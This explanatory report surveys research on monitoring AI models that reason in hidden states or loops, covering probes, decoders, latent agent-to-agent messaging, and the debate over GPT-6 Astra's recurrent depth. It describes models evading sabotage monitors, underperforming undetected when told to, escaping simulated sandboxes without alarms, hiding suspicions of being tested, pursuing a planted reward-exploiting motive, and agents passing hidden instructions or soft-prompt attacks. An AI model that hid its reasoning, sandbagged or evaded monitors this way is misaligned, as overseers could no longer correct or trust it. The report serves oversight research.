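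In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent reasons by feeding its hidden states back in as input, much as Coconut does, and then passes its cache to the next agent. The method needs no training because a fixed table, calculated from the model's own weights, converts the hidden states into usable inputs. Du, Wang and colleagues send the final hidden states instead in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which they describe as a feasibility study. In *StateBridge* (2026), the sender generates a message and passes on the hidden states that produced it.

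Suppose a planning agent tells a programming agent to skip the safety tests. If they communicate in text, the instruction is in the log. If the planner hands over only its cache, the operator's transcript contains the user's request and the finished program, but not the instruction that explains the missing tests. With the approach in *StateBridge*, the operator could also log the message, but the log would omit anything else the hidden states conveyed.

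A text filter between the agents would also have no text to check. An agent that accepts vectors from another agent in effect has an interface that allows soft prompts, so an attacker who controlled the sender could try to attack the receiver with one. These risks are inferred from how the methods work, not from reports of actual attacks. Liu lists the security of such channels among the problems that still need research.

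### Frontier models

No frontier model is publicly known to reason in any of these ways. Engels and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most frontier systems reason in natural language. The experiments with hidden states have also used models much smaller than frontier models. The full-bandwidth models have a billion weights, and the largest Coconut models have about four billion. Soft Thinking has been run on larger models, but they were not trained for it.

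However, companies rarely publish the designs of their closed models, so outsiders can't rule it out. Redwood Research says the cause of GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a change of architecture that lets the model do more computation between written tokens. Such a change wouldn't have to feed hidden states back from one token to the next, since a model can also do more computation before it writes each token.

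## Monitoring reasoning that leaves no text

When a model reasons in hidden states, an operator can record them, but a person can't read the record. Monitoring therefore depends on tools that turn the hidden states into a warning or a description. Researchers have tested three kinds of tool, mostly on small models.

### Three ways to read a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

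score = σ(w · h + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training a probe takes labelled examples, such as hidden states from honest answers and from lies. A probe is cheap to run, but it can detect only the property that its examples illustrate.

The logit lens, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe used on Coconut, projects a hidden state onto the vocabulary to find the highest-scoring words. It needs no labels, but it gives only a list of separate words, so it suits a state that represents a number better than one that represents a plan.

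A trained decoder is a language model that takes a hidden state as input and describes it in sentences. Some decoders answer questions, and Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* used one to extract a secret word from a model that would give hints about the word but never state it.

### An experiment with planted hints

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared readable and hidden reasoning in four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned by feeding six hidden states back in as input, much as Coconut does.

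The two hidden-reasoning versions came from different training methods. CODI trains one model in two roles. As the teacher, it writes its reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it uses hidden states in place of the written reasoning. Training reduces

L(teacher) + L(student) + 20 × L(match),

where the first two terms penalise wrong text and L(match) measures how far apart the two roles' internal states are at the colon just before the answer. SIM-CoT adds a separate decoder, which has to reconstruct the first written step from the first hidden state, the second step from the second state, and so on. CODI's hidden states only have to lead to the right answer, whereas each of SIM-CoT's has to contain a particular step. One might therefore expect SIM-CoT to be easier to monitor.

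Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect when a model relied on a hint. In each test question, a user mentioned what they thought the answer was, and this hint was always correct. The researchers ran the model with and without the hint, and counted it as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Wrong hints would have made the test too easy, because a model seldom reaches the same wrong answer by itself.

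The published CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on arithmetic when given the hint, so the researchers fine-tuned all four versions to use it and, during training, saved copies that relied on it to different degrees. By the end, every version answered at least 93 per cent of hinted questions correctly and did about as well as before on questions without hints.

They then trained two main kinds of monitor. One was a probe on the hidden states at the answer. The other was a language model that read the question, the answer and any reasoning available as text. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the reasoning text came from projecting the hidden states onto the vocabulary.

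The researchers scored the monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the model relied on the hint than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

The first number in each cell is the score on questions like those the monitor trained on, and the second is the score on a different set of questions. The first numbers are calculated from the published second numbers and average changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

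| Model's reasoning | Arithmetic, text monitor | Arithmetic, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Hidden (CODI) | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Hidden (SIM-CoT) | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.53 |

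On familiar arithmetic, every monitor scored about 0.9, whether the reasoning was written or hidden. On common-sense questions, the probe on CODI scored 0.91, while a monitor reading written reasoning scored 0.68. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well reasoning could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to how reliance on a hint shows up in the written reasoning. In arithmetic, the model often calculated one number and then gave the hinted one. Its answer contradicted the last written step in 79 per cent of cases where it relied on the hint and 4 per cent of the others. On the common-sense questions, several lines of reasoning could plausibly support the same answer, so the model could write reasoning that fitted the hint. The reasoning and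 answer were mismatched in only 26 per cent of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 7 per cent of the others. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Changing the questions lowered the scores more. On new common-sense questions, the scores for both hidden-reasoning models fell sharply, and the probe on SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. SIM-CoT's extra training didn't help on familiar questions either. On the common-sense task, SIM-CoT's own decoder produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning "People", for every hidden state.

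### What the probe may have learned

Probes detected use of the hint about as well in the model that gave no reasoning as in any other model, and better on common-sense questions. This makes an optimistic interpretation harder to defend, because that model had no intermediate reasoning for the probes to read.

One possible explanation is that the hints were correct. A model that follows every hint counts as relying on a hint exactly when it would have got the question wrong without it. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising which questions are too hard for the model, without learning how the model reached its answer.

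Ferreira and colleagues also tested monitors that were given only the reasoning. On arithmetic, reading the text mostly worked better for written reasoning, and probing worked better for hidden reasoning. On common-sense questions, scores were generally lower for both. The hidden reasoning therefore contained some evidence that the model relied on the hint, but the main results don't depend on a monitor finding it there.

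A much smaller experiment shows that a probe's high score can mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes on a model with 2.3 million weights that runs its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Some of the inputs leaked information about the reward. The probes scored a perfect 1.0 at every repetition, but so did probes on the input embeddings, before the model had done any reasoning. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes could have been detecting the leak rather than the model's response to it.

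### Recovering the steps of a calculation

Projection can provide more direct evidence about the reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered full solutions for most of the arithmetic problems that Coconut and CODI models got right. In one of their examples, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers projected Coconut's hidden states onto the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at a different step, in that order.

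The method was much less successful when the models answered incorrectly, finding a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of those cases, usually with an incorrect one encoded more strongly. It also depended on taking numbers from the question. Without them, its success rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 per cent even on problems the models answered correctly, because those models stored the results of steps but generally not the numbers that went into them.

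A monitor usually doesn't have the correct solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. They guess which calculation produced each hidden number, change the question, and check whether the number changes as expected. If a state contains 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, then changing the three crosswords to four should produce 40. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the method recovered a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. On wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for this model and up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model, which was based on Llama.

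These checks test what the model calculates, so they are stronger evidence than a list of suggestive words. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* that simple techniques could reveal how a model carries out its hidden reasoning. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe's methods work best when a model solves a problem correctly in the expected way, while a safety monitor has to find the cases where the model is doing something else.

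### What DiffusionGemma's final text leaves out

DiffusionGemma, which repeatedly revises a whole block of text, is a less severe test because it still produces a written chain of thought. Engels and colleagues compared it with Gemma 4, using monitors that read only the finished chain of thought and the answer. The monitors scored similarly on both models, which suggests that the remaining text was informative enough for those tests, not that another tool had replaced it. The researchers had to leave out six sets of tests, five because at least one model hardly responded to the change in the prompt and one because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

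The vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between revisions seem readable, because they consist mostly of guesses at the final text. Across 800 user prompts, more than 85 per cent of the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent were such guesses, even in the earliest revisions.

However, one experiment shows how the final text can omit a necessary step. Researchers asked a model for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some successful attempts, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

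The order of the text can also mislead. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to be placed before the reasoning. The model's fourth draft gave 9. Over the next three revisions, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. The final text reads as if the model had reached 8 before it wrote the reasoning. An operator who saved every draft could see both the missing digit and the order in which the model wrote the text.

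### Decoders that describe hidden states

Natural language autoencoders offer something closer to a readable trace, and researchers have tested them on much larger models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model to work as a pair. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. The score for a pair is

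1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean).

After training, the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Nobody has to label what the hidden states mean, so this method can reveal things researchers wouldn't have thought to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

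Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. It sampled 50 random points from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 per cent on a well-known programming benchmark and less than 1 per cent in real conversations.

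In another test, an AI agent had to discover why a modified Claude model behaved oddly. The model had a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the decoder found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. The result depended on which layer the decoder read. Decoders for a later layer produced text about individual habits but not the motive behind them.

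The descriptions are often wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports how often the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims about the text the model was reading were accurate: 64 per cent of the time for general themes, 28 per cent for people and other named things, and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several positions and confirm important findings by other methods.

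*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether a good reconstruction score implies a true description. Before the main training, the verbaliser normally learns from summaries written by another model. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced these with deliberately false summaries. The resulting pair scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normal pair, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were false. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal pair's claims were accurate. False descriptions may still score well because they usually quote the latest word correctly, which gives the reconstructor much of the information it needs. An operator therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide whether to believe a description.

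### From small experiments to large systems

Monitoring a frontier model would be much harder than these experiments with hidden reasoning. The largest models that Ferreira et al. and Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied had about one billion weights and reasoned in six steps. The arithmetic problems needed only about three calculations on average. A hidden state that represents 40 is also easier to interpret than one that represents a plan to wait until a reviewer is away before making a change, because no single word describes that plan.

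The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They could remove a hint and rerun the model to see whether the hint had mattered. An operator worried about sabotage may have no confirmed examples to train a probe on, and examples from a model told to act badly may not resemble real sabotage.

A monitor that scores well on a test can still raise far more false alarms than real ones in use. Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for good and bad behaviour, and its AUROC is 0.9. If the operator accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless cases, the monitor will catch about 70 per cent of the bad ones. If one case in 1,000 is bad, it will raise roughly 140 false alarms for every bad case it catches. A monitor that reads text has the same problem, but a person can check its alarms by reading the passage that set them off.

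Natural language autoencoders avoid some of these limits, because they work on large models and don't need labels for each kind of misbehaviour. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them on models that also reason in words, and could check many of the decoder's claims against the text. They warn that a model might encode some information in a form that it can't put into words. Compute is another obstacle. The decoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing 1,000 steps of hidden reasoning would take about half a million tokens, if the decoder worked reliably on such states.

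None of these experiments trained a model to evade the tool reading its hidden states. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether hidden reasoning would still reveal the use of hints after reinforcement learning, and cite earlier work in which models learned to evade probes. The training accident at Google created a gap between what a model wrote and what it did. A developer who penalised a model whenever a probe raised an alarm could create a similar gap between what the model's hidden states reveal and what it does, and this gap would be harder to notice.

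### What an outside auditor can check

Replacing text with internal tools also changes who can do the monitoring. The table compares a log of written reasoning with a probe on hidden reasoning.

| | Log of written reasoning | Probe on hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Material needed | The saved text | Saved hidden states, or the weights and all the inputs |
| Preparation | Little, for a reader who knows the subject | Labelled examples from the same model |
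| Looking for something new | Read the log again | Collect new examples and train another probe |
| Moving to a new model | Read its log in the same way | Test the probe again, and probably retrain it |
| Checking an alarm | Read the passage | Run further experiments on the model |

Ferreira and colleagues found that an ordinary language model, with no training for the task, scored 0.87 when it read the written reasoning on new arithmetic questions. The specially trained probe on CODI also scored 0.87, but it needed labelled examples and the model's internal states, whereas an auditor could run the text monitor with only the question and the response.

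With a decoder, an auditor needs fewer labels but still needs access to the model. If a company supplied only the decoder's descriptions, the auditor would have to trust both the company's account of which model they came from and a tool that often adds false details. Written reasoning can also be misleading, but it is part of what the model used to produce its answer, while a description is a second model's guess about the first.

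There is still a good case for internal tools. Written reasoning already leaves things out, and the Claude results suggest that a decoder can find suspicions that a model never writes down. Ferreira and colleagues mention an experiment by Ramjee in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model even when its answer looked harmless. They also suggest designing models for monitoring from the start, for example by training some hidden states specifically to report on the model's behaviour. If such methods continued to work in large models, operators might learn more from hidden reasoning than they now do from most text logs.

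Redwood Research is less confident. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that models that feed hidden states back to themselves, or send them to other agents, could quickly become much harder to monitor. The measure of serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues developed there reflects the same concern. Translating a hidden state into words afterwards doesn't shorten the hidden computation, because the model never has to pass its reasoning through those words.

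Redwood Research leaves open the possibility that some such models could be monitored. It wants companies to publish in advance what evidence would persuade them that a new design hasn't made monitoring worse. One proposed test is to fine-tune a model to complete a harmful side task without being caught. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments, ideally every six months or so. They may not need to see the design itself, since interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements might be enough to verify the company's account of it.

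## Models that do more reasoning between written tokens

A model that computes more before writing each token doesn't need to write as much, so it can be harder to monitor even though its log still looks like ordinary text. One way to add computation is to run the same layers several times for each token. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer, or say that it has recurrent depth.

### Running the same layers again

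In a looped transformer, the hidden state passes through a first group of layers, goes round a middle group several times instead of once, and leaves through a last group that produces the token. If the groups contain a, m and c layers, and the middle group runs r times, the state passes through

a + r × m + c

layers. The middle group uses the same weights on every loop, so extra loops take time but no extra memory for weights. A company can therefore get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, as Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

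The table uses a hypothetical version of the 80-layer model from the earlier depth calculation, in which the middle 60 layers can loop. It gives NLS depth, Sheffield and colleagues' measure of the longest chain of operations between readable tokens.

| Loops | Layers passed through per token | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 6,880 |
| 2 | 140 | 12,040 |
| 4 | 260 | 22,360 |
| 32 | 1,940 | 166,840 |

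A looped model must write a token before it can start the next round of loops. Unlike in Coconut, the amount of hidden computation between written tokens therefore depends only on the number of loops per token.

The chain of reasoning a model can do without relying on its written tokens has a bounded depth if the attention cache works in the usual way, so that layer 20, for example, reads only what layer 20 saved at earlier positions. But some looped designs share one cache between loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an early loop at one position may then read what a late loop saved at the previous position. With four loops per token, a 1,000-token answer could in principle hide a chain of 4,000 loops, and the tokens could be filler.

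### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. The source was an anonymous person who knew about the model's development. About four hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

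Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that Pachocki and several colleagues accused *The Information* of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited how far it used the technique. So Astra almost certainly loops to some extent, but OpenAI has not published the number of loops or how the cache works.

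*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* (2026), another LessWrong post, guesses that the model uses three or four loops. It assumes that without looping the model would be somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If it were exactly half as deep, four loops of the whole stack would bring it to twice GPT-4's depth, the most that Pachocki's statement allows.

Before Pachocki replied, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had written that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He accepted that the reported amount of looping was limited, but mainly feared that OpenAI would continue until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. He had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he said the investigators had relied heavily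 on the agents' written reasoning.

Some critics softened after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called it "great news" but still urged companies to go no further in this direction. Others had expected something mild from the start. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress written reasoning. A model that runs more loops may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger would have the same effect.

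Raschka's comparison holds for two models of equal depth, but a looped model is easier to deepen later. An ordinary model with more layers takes more compute to train from the start, and nobody can add layers once it is in use. A company might train a looped model with few loops to save compute, then raise the number afterwards. Huginn, an academic model with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64.

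Larger models have used fewer loops than Huginn. According to a research summary in the LessWrong post, compiled by the AI model Claude Fable, a later looped model called Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, the largest so far with 20 billion weights, uses two. This may mean that a few loops are most efficient at larger sizes. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that holds at the scale of Astra.

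Looping may make some hidden computation easier to inspect. If a model learns to answer after any number of loops, its state after each loop can be turned into a token. One reader of the post tried this on a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro and found that more than 95 per cent of tokens were the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the rest, but these would show only that one word had replaced another, often just a change of phrasing, and not why.

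### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI's testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

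The system card, OpenAI's longer safety report on the model, measures this control by whether a model obeys instructions about its own reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the release, quotes the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra obeyed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

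OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide a line of reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and stressed that the evasion results came largely from tests that told the model to evade. Those results are therefore much stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does for ordinary users.

### Forty minutes without notes

Researchers can measure how much reasoning a model does between tokens without knowing its design. They test how hard a problem it can solve without writing out any working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, does this with mathematics problems and measures difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need.

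AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes. AISI had little time for testing and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. In December AISI published a fuller study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes. These times are how long the student would need, so they don't mean that Astra thinks for 40 minutes before it answers.

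AISI had expected some decline. Its May report on how oversight might degrade, presented in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on interviews with 25 experts. In December, Taylor and colleagues wrote that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Another group's attempt to measure Astra shows how much such figures depend on the method. The researchers behind *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 sets of tasks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, including mathematics, puzzles and programming. They told Astra to begin its reply with the final answer and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. Each task had an estimate of t, the time a person would take. After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, they fitted a curve that can be written as

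p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s),

where p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon.

To estimate h, the researchers need tasks that the model fails, but Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 sets, and the collection had few long tasks. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted curve was so flat that success fell to 80 per cent for one-minute tasks but reached 50 per cent only for tasks of two and a half hours. The researchers didn't trust this result, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people from two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. They also tried leaving out the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied.

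| Test | Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI mathematics, September | 30 minutes | – |
| AISI mathematics, December | about 40 minutes | at most about 6 minutes |
| Short-answer tasks, real results only | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) |
| Short-answer tasks plus ten imaginary sets | 19 minutes | – |
| Short-answer tasks, uninformative sets left out | 9 minutes | – |

The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A reader objected that the imaginary failures push the estimate away from what the model's real results suggest. The researchers conceded that the method isn't very principled, but replied that a curve fitted to tasks the model nearly always solves isn't informative either. Even the lowest estimate is three times the figure for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 had a different prompt, which may have drawn out less of its ability. *Think Fast* had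 predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

### Why a time horizon is only a proxy

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. No-CoT capability differs from monitorability because it shows how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text, and the model may still write that reasoning down from habit.

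The time horizon also varies widely between kinds of task. Among the task sets with usable estimates, Astra's ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. A horizon for competition mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how long a sabotage plan the model could work out without writing down its reasoning.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* roughly estimates that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon, but six to eight times as many to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models pursue a hidden harmful task. The first estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and the second is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If both are even roughly right, a sixfold rise in the time horizon doesn't mean that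 a model is six times better at evading monitors.

A no-CoT test can also underestimate what a model might hide, because a model in use can reason in writing. OpenAI suggested that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning, since it can't disguise its written reasoning as something else. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write out the technical steps and leave out its motive.

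Even meaningless text can improve a model's answers. In the no-CoT tests, the researchers sometimes added a row of counting numbers after the question. Adding the numbers up to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Each number gives the model another position at which to compute. Someone checking a log of such a run could read every token and still learn nothing about how the model solved the problem.

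Monitors can also watch what a model does. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said that monitors which see both Astra's reasoning and its actions still work reliably. In another AISI experiment, though, a monitor checked only the actions of models as they tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. No-CoT tests don't measure this kind of evasion, since the monitor wasn't reading any reasoning.

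### Architecture or general ability

Korbak says OpenAI believes Astra became harder to monitor because it is more intelligent, not because of its architecture or any direct training pressure on its reasoning. He found that over several generations of OpenAI's models, control over the chain of thought has risen closely in line with how capable the models are without one.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is probably not the whole explanation. It estimates from Astra's general ability that the model's no-CoT time horizon on AISI's test should have been five to nine minutes, but the September estimate was 30 minutes. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control increased as this training went on. The commentary suggests several possible causes besides looping, including accidental pressure on the reasoning,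 and training data that now describes how companies monitor their models.

Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out architecture as an explanation for the jump that AISI measured. It covers all of OpenAI's present frontier models, so Sol could be half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, a fourfold difference. If the time horizon doubles with 1.3 times as many layers, as estimated, then doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, which is close to the measured jump. This calculation shows only that a modest change in depth could matter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is, and loops would probably help less than new layers because they reuse the same weights.

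Astra's scores on individual tasks fit both explanations. It scored 100 per cent, against 63 for GPT-5.5, on a task where each table lookup depended on the result of the one before. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 55 per cent against 1. Greater depth should help with tasks that take many dependent steps, but so should better training. On Sudoku, which also takes many steps, Astra scored only 31 per cent against 25.

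In November OpenAI published a more systematic study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It examined no-CoT capability and models' control over their chain of thought, both of which OpenAI describes as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

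This gives both sides some support, but it weakens the hope that limiting depth would be enough. Developers always try to improve a model's initial training, and if that alone lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down, written reasoning will become less complete even in models that never loop. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Measuring how much looping contributed to Astra would require training similar models with and without it, which only OpenAI is in a position to do.

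### Publishing a model's depth

The argument over Astra began with an anonymous source, and the main evidence on the other side was a short post by an executive. A week after the release, Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, proposed that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models and have outsiders verify the figures. The rule would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. It would include prototypes that never leave the company, partly because abandoning a bad design is cheaper at that stage.

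A company could reveal less about its design by giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison is close to this, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so no outsider can turn "within a factor of two" into a number.

Companies would also have to count operations in the same way. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* cites a criterion from the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model stops relying mainly on text once it can perform 100,000 operations in a row without writing any. By Roger's count, GPT-3 performs about 400 operations per token, so it could loop 250 times before reaching 100,000. Sheffield and colleagues count much smaller operations, and by their method the 80-layer model in the table above would pass 100,000 on its twentieth loop.

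Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would require companies to give up some intellectual property, and argues that the public interest justifies this. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in reported depth that looping is worthwhile, but secrecy has a similar risk. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race "into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting, and a verified figure would have been more convincing than his own word. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compared the situation to arguing on social media about a company's finances when nobody has audited its accounts.

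A more serious objection is that, if OpenAI is right that general ability is the main cause, a company could report the same modest depth for every release while its models wrote down less and less of their reasoning. Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measure, which compares the rise in a model's no-CoT scores with the rise in its overall ability. This would reveal a new method that gives silent reasoning an unusually large boost, whether through architecture or training. But if written reasoning declined only in step with rising general ability, the result would still look normal. The measure also requires the model to do its best on the test, and Astra can underperform without detection when told to. Depth also doesn't capture all communication between agents, because sharing parts of an attention cache can allow a good deal of hidden communication while adding little depth.

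Disclosure alone would not oblige a company to stop. Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety standards that independent auditors or governments could enforce. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it has not publicly specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.
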